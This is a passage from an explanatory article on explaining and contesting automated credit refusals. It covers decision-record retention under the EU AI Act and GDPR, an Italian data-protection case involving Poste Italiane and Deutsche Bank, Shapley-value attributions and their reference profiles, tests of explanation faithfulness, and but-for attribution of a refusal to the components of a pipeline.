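A simpler safeguard would be for the bank to compute a commitment to the whole record on the day of the decision and print the resulting string on the letter. If the applicant later obtained the record, anyone could use the string to check whether the bank had changed it since. The check would not detect anything the bank had left out of the record originally.

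### How long to keep it

Zhu and colleagues list "verifiable logging" among the safeguards that agent systems will need in critical settings. The AI Act's logging duty is fairly loose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It specifies the minimum a log must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A lender could record only that its system ran at 10:42 and recommended refusal, and argue that it had complied, although nobody could reconstruct the decision from that log.

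Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the system's provider and deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The EU has postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027 for credit and recruitment systems.

Six months is a short time for someone who first has to discover that something went wrong. In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the recorded information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

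Article 5 of the GDPR allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need them. A bank's complete decision record contains details of an applicant's finances, so keeping every record indefinitely exposes applicants to leaks and misuse. However, Article 17 exempts data that are necessary for legal claims from the right to erasure, and Article 18 lets a person who needs the data for a claim ask the organisation to restrict their use instead of deleting them.

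The bank can also reduce what it stores. The income tool may have read hundreds of transactions, including medical bills and donations, but to find the mistake the applicant needs only the list of accounts and the total for each. The bank could keep those and delete the individual payments sooner. It could not then rerun the income check, which might matter if the tool had misread a payment instead of missing an account.

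### A loan file held by two companies

The decision record may also be split between companies, as it was in a case before Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for one of the BancoPosta loans that Poste offers with Deutsche Bank. The bank refused, and she complained to the Garante in January 2024. On 7 October 2026 the Garante adopted two decisions, no. 746 on Deutsche Bank (document 10310707 on its website) and no. 747 on Poste (document 10310391).

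According to the Garante's note, quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*, Poste collected the applications and identified a suitable product, while Deutsche Bank assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) reports the complainant's statement that the application form had no space for her salary because Poste, which was also her employer, supplied the figure directly to the bank. If that figure had been wrong, she would have had no entry of her own on the form to compare it with.

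The bank told the Garante that applicants receive only the outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. According to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*, the bank could use a free-text field on a shared platform to tell Poste why it had refused an application, so that Poste could explain the refusal. In this case the field contained information from a credit database. The complainant objected that Poste staff handling loan applications could see her net income and existing commitments there.

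The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000 because their privacy notices did not properly identify who received applicants' data. It found that both companies acted independently, although their agreements described each as processing data on the other's behalf. A provenance graph that copied its "acted on behalf of" links from those agreements would have assigned responsibility wrongly.

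Contestability notes that the decisions contain no finding that the refusal was automated and do not assess whether the complainant received adequate reasons. But they show how hard it can be to assemble a file afterwards. Someone in her position would have to know that both Poste and the bank had a part in the decision, then ask Poste about the salary and the bank about the credit assessment. To keep a joint record, the companies would need a shared case number, a note of which company created each entry, and matching retention periods.

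Both companies erased the complainant's data during the investigation, as she had originally requested. If those data included the figures behind the refusal, nobody can now use them to check the decision. Help Consumatori also reports that Deutsche Bank has told its staff to put less personal and credit information in their messages about loans. This protects applicants' privacy from curious staff, but it may also leave post office clerks with less to tell applicants who ask why they were refused.

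## Attributing a model's score to facts about the person

With the decision record and the right version of the credit model, the bank can work out why the applicant's score was 0.18. The usual tool is a feature attribution, like the one that produced "short credit history" for the letter. The most popular kind uses a formula from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what a group gains by working together.

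### The Shapley value

Suppose a carpenter working alone earns €60 a day, a painter working alone earns €30, and together they earn €120. If the carpenter arrives first, the carpenter adds €60 and the painter adds €60. If the painter arrives first, the painter adds €30 and the carpenter adds €90. Their Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, which are €75 for the carpenter and €45 for the painter.

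For a group of *n* people, the Shapley value of person *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out person *i*, including the empty group. *v*(*S*) is what that group earns by itself, so the second bracket is what person *i* adds by joining. |*S*| is the group's size, and the first bracket is the share of all possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before person *i*.

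*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) lists four properties that, together, only this method of division has. The shares add up to the total. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and two people who always add the same amount get equal shares. If the group does two jobs, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from the separate jobs.

To explain a score, the software treats the features as the people and the model's output as the earnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this approach its best-known form, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP starts from the model's average output, *φ*₀, and adds one contribution per feature until it reaches the person's score:

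*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + … + *φₙ*

If the average score at the bank were 0.10, the contributions for this applicant would add up to 0.08. A single contribution could be larger than 0.08, because features in the applicant's favour have negative contributions. Calculating the contributions exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations and thirty have about a billion, so software often estimates the contributions from a sample.

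### What replaces an absent feature

A credit model usually cannot score an application with the income left out, so the software has to put some other value in its place. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not specify which value to substitute.

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the model's output over people who share the feature values already present. Another version draws the missing values from random applicants, whether or not they resemble the person. A third, which Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), takes all the missing values from one fixed case, the reference profile.

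Merrick and Taly use an invented moving company to show how much the choice matters. The company's model recommends every man and no women. The company records whether applicants are good at lifting, but the model ignores this. In the data, all the good lifters are men, and 90% of applicants are men, so the model's average output is 0.9. A man who lifts well gets 1, and the attribution has to account for the 0.1 difference between his score and the average.

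SHAP's definition gives 0.05 to being a man and 0.05 to lifting. Anyone who lifts well must be a man, so including lifting in the calculation raises the expected output to 1 even before sex is included. Drawing the missing values at random gives the full 0.10 to being a man and nothing to lifting. The first result would badly mislead someone checking the model for discrimination.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict diabetes progression on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet SHAP's definition also attributed part of its predictions to the other seven.

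SHAP's definition has the advantage of staying close to combinations of values that occur in real life. Replacing features one by one can create an applicant who owes €9,000 on a card with a €5,000 limit while using 20% of it, and a model's output for such a case means little. But US law on credit notices favours the other versions. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notice rules, reasons for a refusal based on a credit score must relate only to factors the system actually scored. A method that attributes part of a score to features the model doesn't use could put one of them in the notice.

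### Riskier than average, or too risky to pass

Anyone who uses a reference profile must decide whose profile to use. For example, a lender's model might use two features, where *U* is the share of available credit the applicant is using and *D* is the number of payments they missed in the past year. The risk score is *s* = 2*U* + *D*, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.5. An applicant with *U* = 0.8 and *D* = 1 scores 2.6 and is refused.

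Because this model only adds its features together, the order makes no difference. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

| Reference profile | Its score | Gap to explain | Contribution of *U* | Contribution of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (*U* = 0.3, *D* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Just passes, no missed payment (*U* = 0.7, *D* = 0) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
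| Just passes, one missed payment (*U* = 0.2, *D* = 1) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

This person's main problem is heavy use of credit when they are compared with the average applicant, but the missed payment when they are compared with someone who just passes and has missed no payments. Both calculations are correct. The average applicant clears the cutoff by 0.7, so the first comparison explains why this person looks riskier than most people, including a 0.7 difference they didn't need to make up to pass. The second comparison better explains why they missed the cutoff, which is what a refused applicant wants to know.

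Even that question has more than one answer. The missed payment is the main reason under one of the table's two borderline profiles and has no weight under the other, although both profiles have the same score. The main reason is also not necessarily the thing to fix, since the applicant would score 1.6 without the missed payment and still fail.

Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the minimum passing score. It may also use any other method with substantially similar results. The commentary assumes a system in which each factor earns points and more points are better. For a model that only adds, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the same calculation, a weight multiplied by a distance from an average. In a model with interactions, where the effect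 of one factor depends on another, a factor has no points of its own, and Shapley values are one possible substitute.

A lender could therefore refuse the applicant in the example and lawfully put either reason first. The notice would probably mention both, since the model uses only two features. When a model uses thirty, the comparison can determine which reasons appear at all, because listing more than four is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

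Merrick and Taly used a model trained on loans from Lending Club, a US lending company, to explain the refusal of a high-income borrower whose estimated risk was 0.28. They compared the borrower with all applicants and with accepted applicants. In the comparison with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the estimate after rounding. In the comparison with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, so in this case the choice of comparison group changed the supporting reasons but not the main one.

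Averaging over many reference profiles can also hide a feature's influence. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. Yet the hour was the largest contributor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction in some and lowered it in others, so the effects largely cancelled out in the average. With only 100 reference profiles, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average contribution ran from −36 to 15 rentals. A lender relying on a small sample might not know whether a feature had counted for or against the applicant.

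### A procedure for credit refusals

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo turned baseline Shapley into a procedure for writing adverse action notices. They tested it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, using ten features and a 25% cutoff for the estimated probability of default.

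The procedure measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. A probability of 25% means odds of one to three, or log-odds of about −1.1. Credit models often add up the contributions of their features on this scale, so differences in risk are easier to divide among the features.

Some of the ten features overlap heavily. For example, three measure late payments, and two count how often lenders have asked to see the customer's credit file. Nair and colleagues group such features and replace each group as a whole, which leaves five groups to explain. This also avoids some of the impossible applicants created by replacing related features separately.

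The lender chooses a reference profile with a score in the range it approves. One example uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives an estimated default probability of 1.6%.

Next, the software computes the baseline Shapley values. It runs the model on every mixture of the two profiles, with some groups set to the refused applicant's values and the rest to the reference values. With five groups, this takes 32 runs. Averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the two-feature score above had an extra term, the product *UD*, and the reference was the profile with *U* = 0.7 and *D* = 0. Raising *U* to 0.8 would add 0.2 to the score before the missed payment is included and 0.3 afterwards, so its contribution would be the average, 0.25. The missed payment would contribute 1.75, and together they would account for the whole gap of 2.0.

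Finally, the lender names the largest contributions. One simulated applicant had an estimated default probability of 29.4%. The age of their credit history accounted for 59.4% of the gap and credit inquiries for 36.2%, so those would be the reasons in the notice. Another applicant had an estimated probability of 85.8%. Late payments accounted for 75.7% of the gap and credit age for 30.2%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour. Without grouping, the three late-payment features had shares of 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6%, so three of the four reasons in a notice could have described the same problem.

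The weak point of the example is its reference profile. The applicant at 29.4% missed the cutoff by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the procedure divided up the applicant's entire 3.24 distance from the reference profile. About 93% of that distance lay on the reference profile's side of the cutoff, where the lender would have approved the loan anyway. In this respect, the result is more like the comparison with an average applicant than the one with applicants who barely pass.

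Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference profile open, and say the method works with any of them. One option they consider is the approved profile closest to the refused applicant, which would show the smallest change needed. But this profile differs between applicants, which may be hard to explain to customers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a US bank's procedure based on baseline Shapley values and concluded that the rules and purposes of credit notices justify some of its choices but leave others unresolved.

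### When the main reason changes with the reference group

A lender that follows the commentary and compares a refused applicant only with people who just passed still has to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit records, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants.

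They compared each refused applicant they studied with two groups of 50 people whose scores had just passed. The first group was a random sample from a narrow band of passing scores. The second contained the people in that band whom the model's trees most often sorted into the same final branches as the applicant, so the model treated them as similar.

One refused applicant had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of their credit limit. The table gives the results on the log-odds scale.

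| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
| People with at least one late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit (limit, balance and share used) | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The main reason changed from late payments to revolving credit, although the applicant and the model were the same and the total gap hardly moved. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments explained less of the gap. The largest remaining difference was that the similar group used much less of their credit.

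Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was especially large, but switching the comparison group changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants they examined. They knew the true risk of every simulated applicant, so they could check how much the model's errors mattered. With the same comparison group, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same main reason for 93.2% of these applicants. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

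They regard the choice as a policy question that mathematics cannot settle. The random group fits the commentary better, since the commentary's wording refers to the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score and does not require them to resemble the person. A lender using similar people would have to argue that its results were "substantially similar", which is difficult when a third of the main reasons change. Comparing an applicant with similar people can still be useful, because it can show what distinguished the applicant from people with comparable problems who got credit. A lender should choose the group in advance and store the reference profiles in the decision record, so that it cannot pick the group that gives the most convenient reasons.

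The credit history row shows that the age of this applicant's oldest account counted against them in the comparison with the random group, even though the account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built the simulation so that an older history meant higher risk for people using much of their credit. A notice need not say how a factor counted, so it could accurately list "length of credit history", and the applicant would almost certainly think their history was too short. Nair and colleagues would avoid this by requiring the model to follow expected patterns, such as never raising its risk estimate because a credit history is longer.

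### A reason for the score and evidence of default

An applicant might accept that revolving credit explains the gap in their score and still ask whether it shows that they are likely to default. Sudjianto and Burakov treat this as a separate question. Their measure, conditional weight of evidence, is the change in the log-odds of default when the lender learns one feature, or one group of related features, after it already knows everything else in the record:

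*Wⱼ* = log-odds of default given the full record − log-odds of default given the record without *j*

Suppose people with the same late payments, credit age and other details as the applicant default 10% of the time, and learning about the applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the log-odds rise by the natural logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81. This calculation doesn't use a cutoff or a group of people who passed.

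For the applicant in the table, the true weights of evidence were 2.01 for late payments, 1.05 for revolving credit and 0.04 for the age of their credit history. Late payments were the stronger sign of default, even though revolving credit was the main reason in the comparison with similar people. The age of the history gave almost no information about this person's risk once the rest was known, yet it contributed 0.40 to the gap in the other comparison.

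A feature can also affect a person's score when its weight of evidence is zero. If two features record the same missed payment, neither adds evidence once the lender knows the other, so both have a weight of zero. The model may still use both to raise the score. A notice based on the weights would leave out the missed payment, although it helped cause the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore say that a weight of evidence is not a reason for an adverse action notice. The weight would be more useful to someone arguing that a factor is weak evidence about them in particular.

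A real lender would have to estimate these weights without knowing the true risk. In the simulation, the more accurate of the two methods for estimating an individual record's weights had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the group of features. These errors are small compared with a weight of 2.01 but large compared with one of 0.04. The method also requires an accurate model of the full record.

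### Causes outside the model

All these calculations start with the feature values the model received and end with its output. In the invented loan case, the applicant's score of 0.18 had passed. The calculations could still correctly divide the gap between that score and the average, and the letter's software would give no sign that anything was wrong.

Comparing the applicant with someone who just passed would expose the problem. If that person's score was 0.20, the gap would be −0.02, because the applicant did better, so there would be no shortfall to explain. A bank could automate this check so that the software doesn't take reasons from the credit model when the applicant's score has passed. This would prevent the false reason, though the bank would still have to find the actual reason for its decision.

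The 35% rule and the reviewer are not features of the credit model, so they cannot receive a contribution, whichever reference profile the bank chooses. Nair and colleagues note that real credit decisions are usually more complex than a score and a cutoff, and that a person guided by the model may make the decision.

If verified income is one of the model's features, the attribution can correctly show that low income raised the estimated risk. But it is calculated from the €1,900 figure, so it cannot reveal the missed account.

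Shapley's method can also attribute the final decision to the income tool, the policy search and the reviewer, instead of attributing the score to features. The bank would then have to rerun the whole pipeline for each combination of these components, rather than only the credit model.

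## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and informative

Attribution methods can give different reasons for the same score. To test which reasons are faithful, researchers change some of the applicant's features, run the model again, and compare the new score with the one they expected from the attribution.

### Three tests of faithfulness

The two-feature lending model from the previous section, *s* = 2*U* + *D*, can illustrate how three common tests work. The refused applicant scores 2.6 and the average applicant 0.8. Credit use (*U*) contributes 1.0 to the gap and missed payments (*D*) contribute 0.8.

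Infidelity measures how badly the contributions predict changes in the score:

Infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *x* is the applicant's case and *φ* is the list of contributions. *I* is a change to the case, with a 1 for each feature that switches to the average applicant's value and a 0 for each that stays the same. *φ* · *I* is the drop in the score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Switching credit use alone lowers the score by 1.0 and switching missed payments alone lowers it by 0.8, as predicted, so the infidelity is zero. An attribution of 1.4 and 0.4 would have the same total but be wrong by 0.4 each time, giving an infidelity of 0.16.

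The other two tests apply to a short list of reasons, *R*, like the one in a credit notice:

Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

As before, removing a feature means giving it the average applicant's value. A low sufficiency figure is good, because it means the listed features produce most of the score by themselves. If the notice names only credit use, keeping that feature alone lowers the score by 0.8, to 1.8, so the sufficiency figure is 0.8. If it names only missed payments, the figure is 1.0. A high comprehensiveness figure is good, because it means the score depends heavily on the listed features. Removing credit use lowers the score by 1.0 and removing missed payments lowers it by 0.8, so credit use is the better feature to name on both tests.

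In a model that only adds its features together, these two tests always rank lists in the same order, because the two figures for any list add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference profile, which is 1.8 here.

### How the tests can disagree

When features interact, the tests can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests rank some explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to a case with four features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions for that score, each with a list of its top two features.

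| Attribution | Contributions of features 1 to 4 | Features listed | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one test. Much of the conflict comes from a single altered case, which keeps only features 1 and 2 and scores 1. This low score hurts A on sufficiency, because A's two features produce almost nothing by themselves, and helps C on comprehensiveness, because removing C's two features leaves the same case.

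Shanklin and colleagues describe three choices behind any test of this kind: the comparisons (which altered cases to run), the assessment (what counts as a good result in each one) and the aggregation (how to combine the results). They rewrote eight published tests in these terms. One uses the same kind of altered cases as infidelity but calculates the correlation between predicted and actual drops instead of averaging the squared errors. Doubling every contribution in a perfect attribution would make its infidelity score much worse but leave the correlation unchanged.

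On their account, the word "faithful" does not settle these choices. A list of two features could mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and someone can check either claim against the model. The person choosing a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for. That seems right, but it means that a bank reporting "our explanations passed a faithfulness test" has told a regulator very little unless it names the test.

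### A notice that omits the most useful correction

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5 regardless of the other factors, bringing the total to 9.5.

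The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the applicant had missed the cutoff by 3.5, correcting either unnamed factor alone would reverse the decision, but correcting either named factor alone would not. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

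Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also give different rankings for this notice. The Shapley notice scores best on sufficiency, because late payments and inquiries, when only they are kept, account for 5.5 of the 9.5, more than any other pair. Removing them lowers the log-odds by 5.5, but removing late payments and credit use lowers the log-odds by 7, so a notice that names one of the interacting factors scores better on comprehensiveness.

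Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone can also fail, as Shanklin and colleagues show. In their counterexample, the model adds a penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short history, high credit use, or both. An applicant with both problems who corrects only one still gets the full penalty. Each factor's individual effect is therefore zero, so the notice would omit the largest penalty in the score. The Shapley values are 2 and 2, as in the first example, although that applicant needed to correct only one factor and this one needs to correct both.

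Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects. A lender could at least check whether an unnamed factor would make more difference than a named one. With four factors, an exact Shapley calculation already runs all 16 combinations, so the lender has the figures it needs for this check.

Attributions were also less accurate when features interacted in a test where the right answers were known. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) trained neural networks on artificial data with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the outcome. When the features' effects added up, about 80% of the features that SHAP ranked highest were the right ones. When some features multiplied each other, 48% were, compared with an average of 30% for picking six features at random. The rival method that the paper introduces scored 52%. The right answers came from the formula used to generate the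 data, so some of the apparent errors may reflect what the networks had learned.

### What an explanation reveals about other cases

A faithful explanation can still be useless. A bank could explain a score of 0.18 by stating that the model's output was 0.18, which is accurate but tells the applicant nothing new. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that an explanation must narrow down how the model could behave on other cases.

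Their definition starts with what the recipient already knows about the type of model. An applicant might know only that it is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. The score rules out every tree that would have given this applicant a different score, and *F*predict is the set of trees that remain. The explanation may rule out more, leaving the smaller set *F*explain. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample *S* of other people, there is some chance that the remaining trees can produce fewer patterns of scores than before:

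Pr(*F*explain|*S* ⊊ *F*predict|*S*) > 0

The notation "|*S*" means that only the scores of people in the sample count, and "⊊" means that the first set is contained in the second but not equal to it.

If the recipient knows that the model is a weighted sum, they can work out the whole formula from one person's score and the gradient (how fast the score changes as each feature changes), and then calculate anyone's score. But if the model's output might also have tiny, rapid fluctuations, the gradient at one point could reflect one of these and reveal nothing about anyone else's score. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation.

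| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its steepness | The steepness has a limit and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP, drawing missing values at random | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a maximum depth |
| Anchor (an if-then rule) with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a maximum depth |
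| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a maximum depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests it applies to one person. An anchor with no exceptions is informative even without a limit on depth, and so is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest case with a different outcome. Both show that a whole region of cases gets the same outcome. Practical search programs, however, do not guarantee finding the closest case.

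The result for SHAP is perhaps the most surprising, because SHAP runs the model on many altered cases. Yet the attribution depends only on the model's average output and its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can single out each of 1,000 other people and give them any scores without changing the applicant's attribution. Even with 10,000 SHAP explanations from one lender, a consumer group could not rule out any pattern of scores for other people without a limit on the model's complexity.

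These proofs concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. A recipient might still reasonably judge one pattern much more likely than another, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. The proofs also assume that features vary continuously, but many credit features are counts, such as the number of missed payments, and many applicants share the same value. The positive results are modest too, because an explanation counts as informative if it narrows the possibilities even slightly.

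A lender can still usefully tell applicants something about the model's complexity along with the attribution. For a single tree, a depth limit of three is informative because the tree can give at most eight different scores. The same limit is much less informative for a model that adds up 200 such trees, as many credit models do, because the combined model could in principle have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ different outputs.

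### Measured differences between tools, codings and runs

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (July 2023), Blattner, Spiess and the US non-profit FinRegLab ran an early large test of tools for explaining credit models. They compared tools from seven companies, along with some free ones, on models built from real US credit records. They changed the features each tool had picked out, in ways that favoured the applicant, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Some tools picked features that lowered the risk more than closely related or randomly chosen features did, but others did no better than random choice.

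The more accurate tools also tended to agree with each other, especially when the researchers grouped related features, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Because the data provider had hidden many of the feature names, the researchers could not check the reasons applicants would have received in a notice. The tools may have changed in the more than three years since then, but a lender still cannot assume that a product sold for this purpose works.

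Even one tool can give different results if someone describes the same fact differently. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and gave the model the median age of each range, age fell to fifth place, although the model and its prediction for that person did not change.

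In another experiment, they retrained the model each time they changed the age grouping, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. Part of that change may be real, since a model trained on age ranges can learn something different from one trained on exact ages. The first experiment is more troubling for an applicant because only the description of their age had changed. A bank should therefore store the coding in the decision record along with the model version, especially because a company could choose a coding that hides the influence of age or race.

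SHAP contributions can also change between runs on the same model and case, because the software usually fills in missing features from a random sample of past cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it five times on each case with samples of 100. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, with a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, each run gave a different top three features. One run ranked loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest.

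That applicant was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. In the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, with the same type of neural network, the leading feature changed at least once in five runs for 67.7% of people, compared with 8.1% in the German data. The contributions usually moved only slightly, but when several are nearly equal, a small movement changes their order, and a notice that lists the top reasons depends on that order.

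Larger samples make the results more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of paired runs with different top threes fell from 49% with samples of 100 to 19% with samples of 1,600. Replacing the random sample with 100 constructed, typical cases also makes the results much more stable, but 78% to 90% of the resulting top threes differed from those calculated with all the training data. Getting the same answer from repeated runs therefore does not show that it is the intended answer. A lender can avoid random sampling by using one stored reference profile and running every combination, as the Wells Fargo procedure does.

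The notice cannot avoid the effects of retraining in the same way. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same data with different random settings, the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. More generally, the paper finds that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second, so a faithful attribution has to change with the model. Grouping such features, as Nair and colleagues do, would stop the notice from depending on which one the model happened to use.

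### Models that people can read

These problems are a reason to use a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 article, and Günther and colleagues quote her warning that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". The model *s* = 2*U* + *D* with a cutoff of 1.5 is an example. An applicant who has the formula can calculate that they would pass if they reduced their credit use to 25%, even with the missed payment on record. They can also check the lender's arithmetic and work out how the model would treat anyone else.

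To get these benefits, the applicant needs the model itself. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can be uninformative even for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be arbitrarily complicated. A lender that builds a readable model but sends applicants only the feature contributions for their own case keeps most of the benefits for itself. Publishing the full formula would let everyone see how the model works, but a lender may regard it as a trade secret.

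The usual objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. A more complex model may identify people who would repay but whom a simple one would refuse, and those people would probably prefer a loan to a clear explanation. Blattner and Spiess mention this possible benefit but did not test the value of readable models. The loss of accuracy depends on the lender's data, so a lender would have to build both kinds of model and compare them. Nair and colleagues propose a middle option, a complex model that has to follow expected patterns.

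Even a readable model explains only its own part of the decision. In the invented loan case, a published points table would have shown the applicant that their score passed. That would have been an improvement, and it might have led them to complain, but it would not have explained the refusal.

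## Finding which part of the pipeline decided

To explain the loan refusal, the bank has to compare whole components instead of features. It can switch off one component at a time, rerun the case and see whether the loan is still refused. In November 2026, Chaughule and colleagues published a method for doing this, called decision-source attribution, together with an audit of the pipeline for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions mentioned earlier.

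### Switching off one component at a time

The method treats a decision *d* as a function *g* of the outputs *o* of *n* components:

*d* = *g*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *oₙ*)

In the loan case, *g* returns a refusal if the score is above 0.20, or if the language model applies the 35% clause and finds that repayments exceed the limit. Otherwise it returns an approval.

The analyst first names the outcome to explain, here the refusal, because a component can cause one outcome and not another. In the cryptocurrency pipeline, a fixed rule alone can flag a transaction, but a suspicious activity report also requires the transaction to have a high risk score.

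Next, the analyst chooses a stand-in output for each component, which the rest of the pipeline receives when that component is off. Chaughule and colleagues call this stand-in a null policy. The other components must be able to process it, and it should represent what the pipeline would do without the missing component. For example, a language model that is off gives no opinion, and a fixed rule that is off never fires.

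The but-for test replaces one component's output with its stand-in and leaves the way the other components work unchanged. If the outcome changes, the component is a but-for cause. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that courts use the same test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first.

| Component | Recorded output | Stand-in | Result with the stand-in | But-for cause? |
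|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tool | €1,900 | Declared income of €2,600 | Ratio of 26.9%, approval | Yes |
| Policy search | The 35% clause | No clause | No limit to apply, approval | Yes |
| Language model | Refuse | No recommendation | Only the score counts, approval | Yes |
| Credit model | 0.18 | No objection to the applicant | Refusal | No |
| Reviewer | Confirmed | Passes the recommendation on | Refusal | No |

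The letter took its reason from the credit model, which fails the test.

As in any replay, later components have to run again on the changed input. Otherwise the recommendation would stay the same, and the tool would wrongly appear to have made no difference.

### Dividing the credit

Three components pass the but-for test, and each looks fully responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that testing steps one at a time counts a joint failure more than once, because when two steps have to go wrong together, each appears to account for the whole failure. In the loan case, the three effects would add up to three refusals when there was only one.

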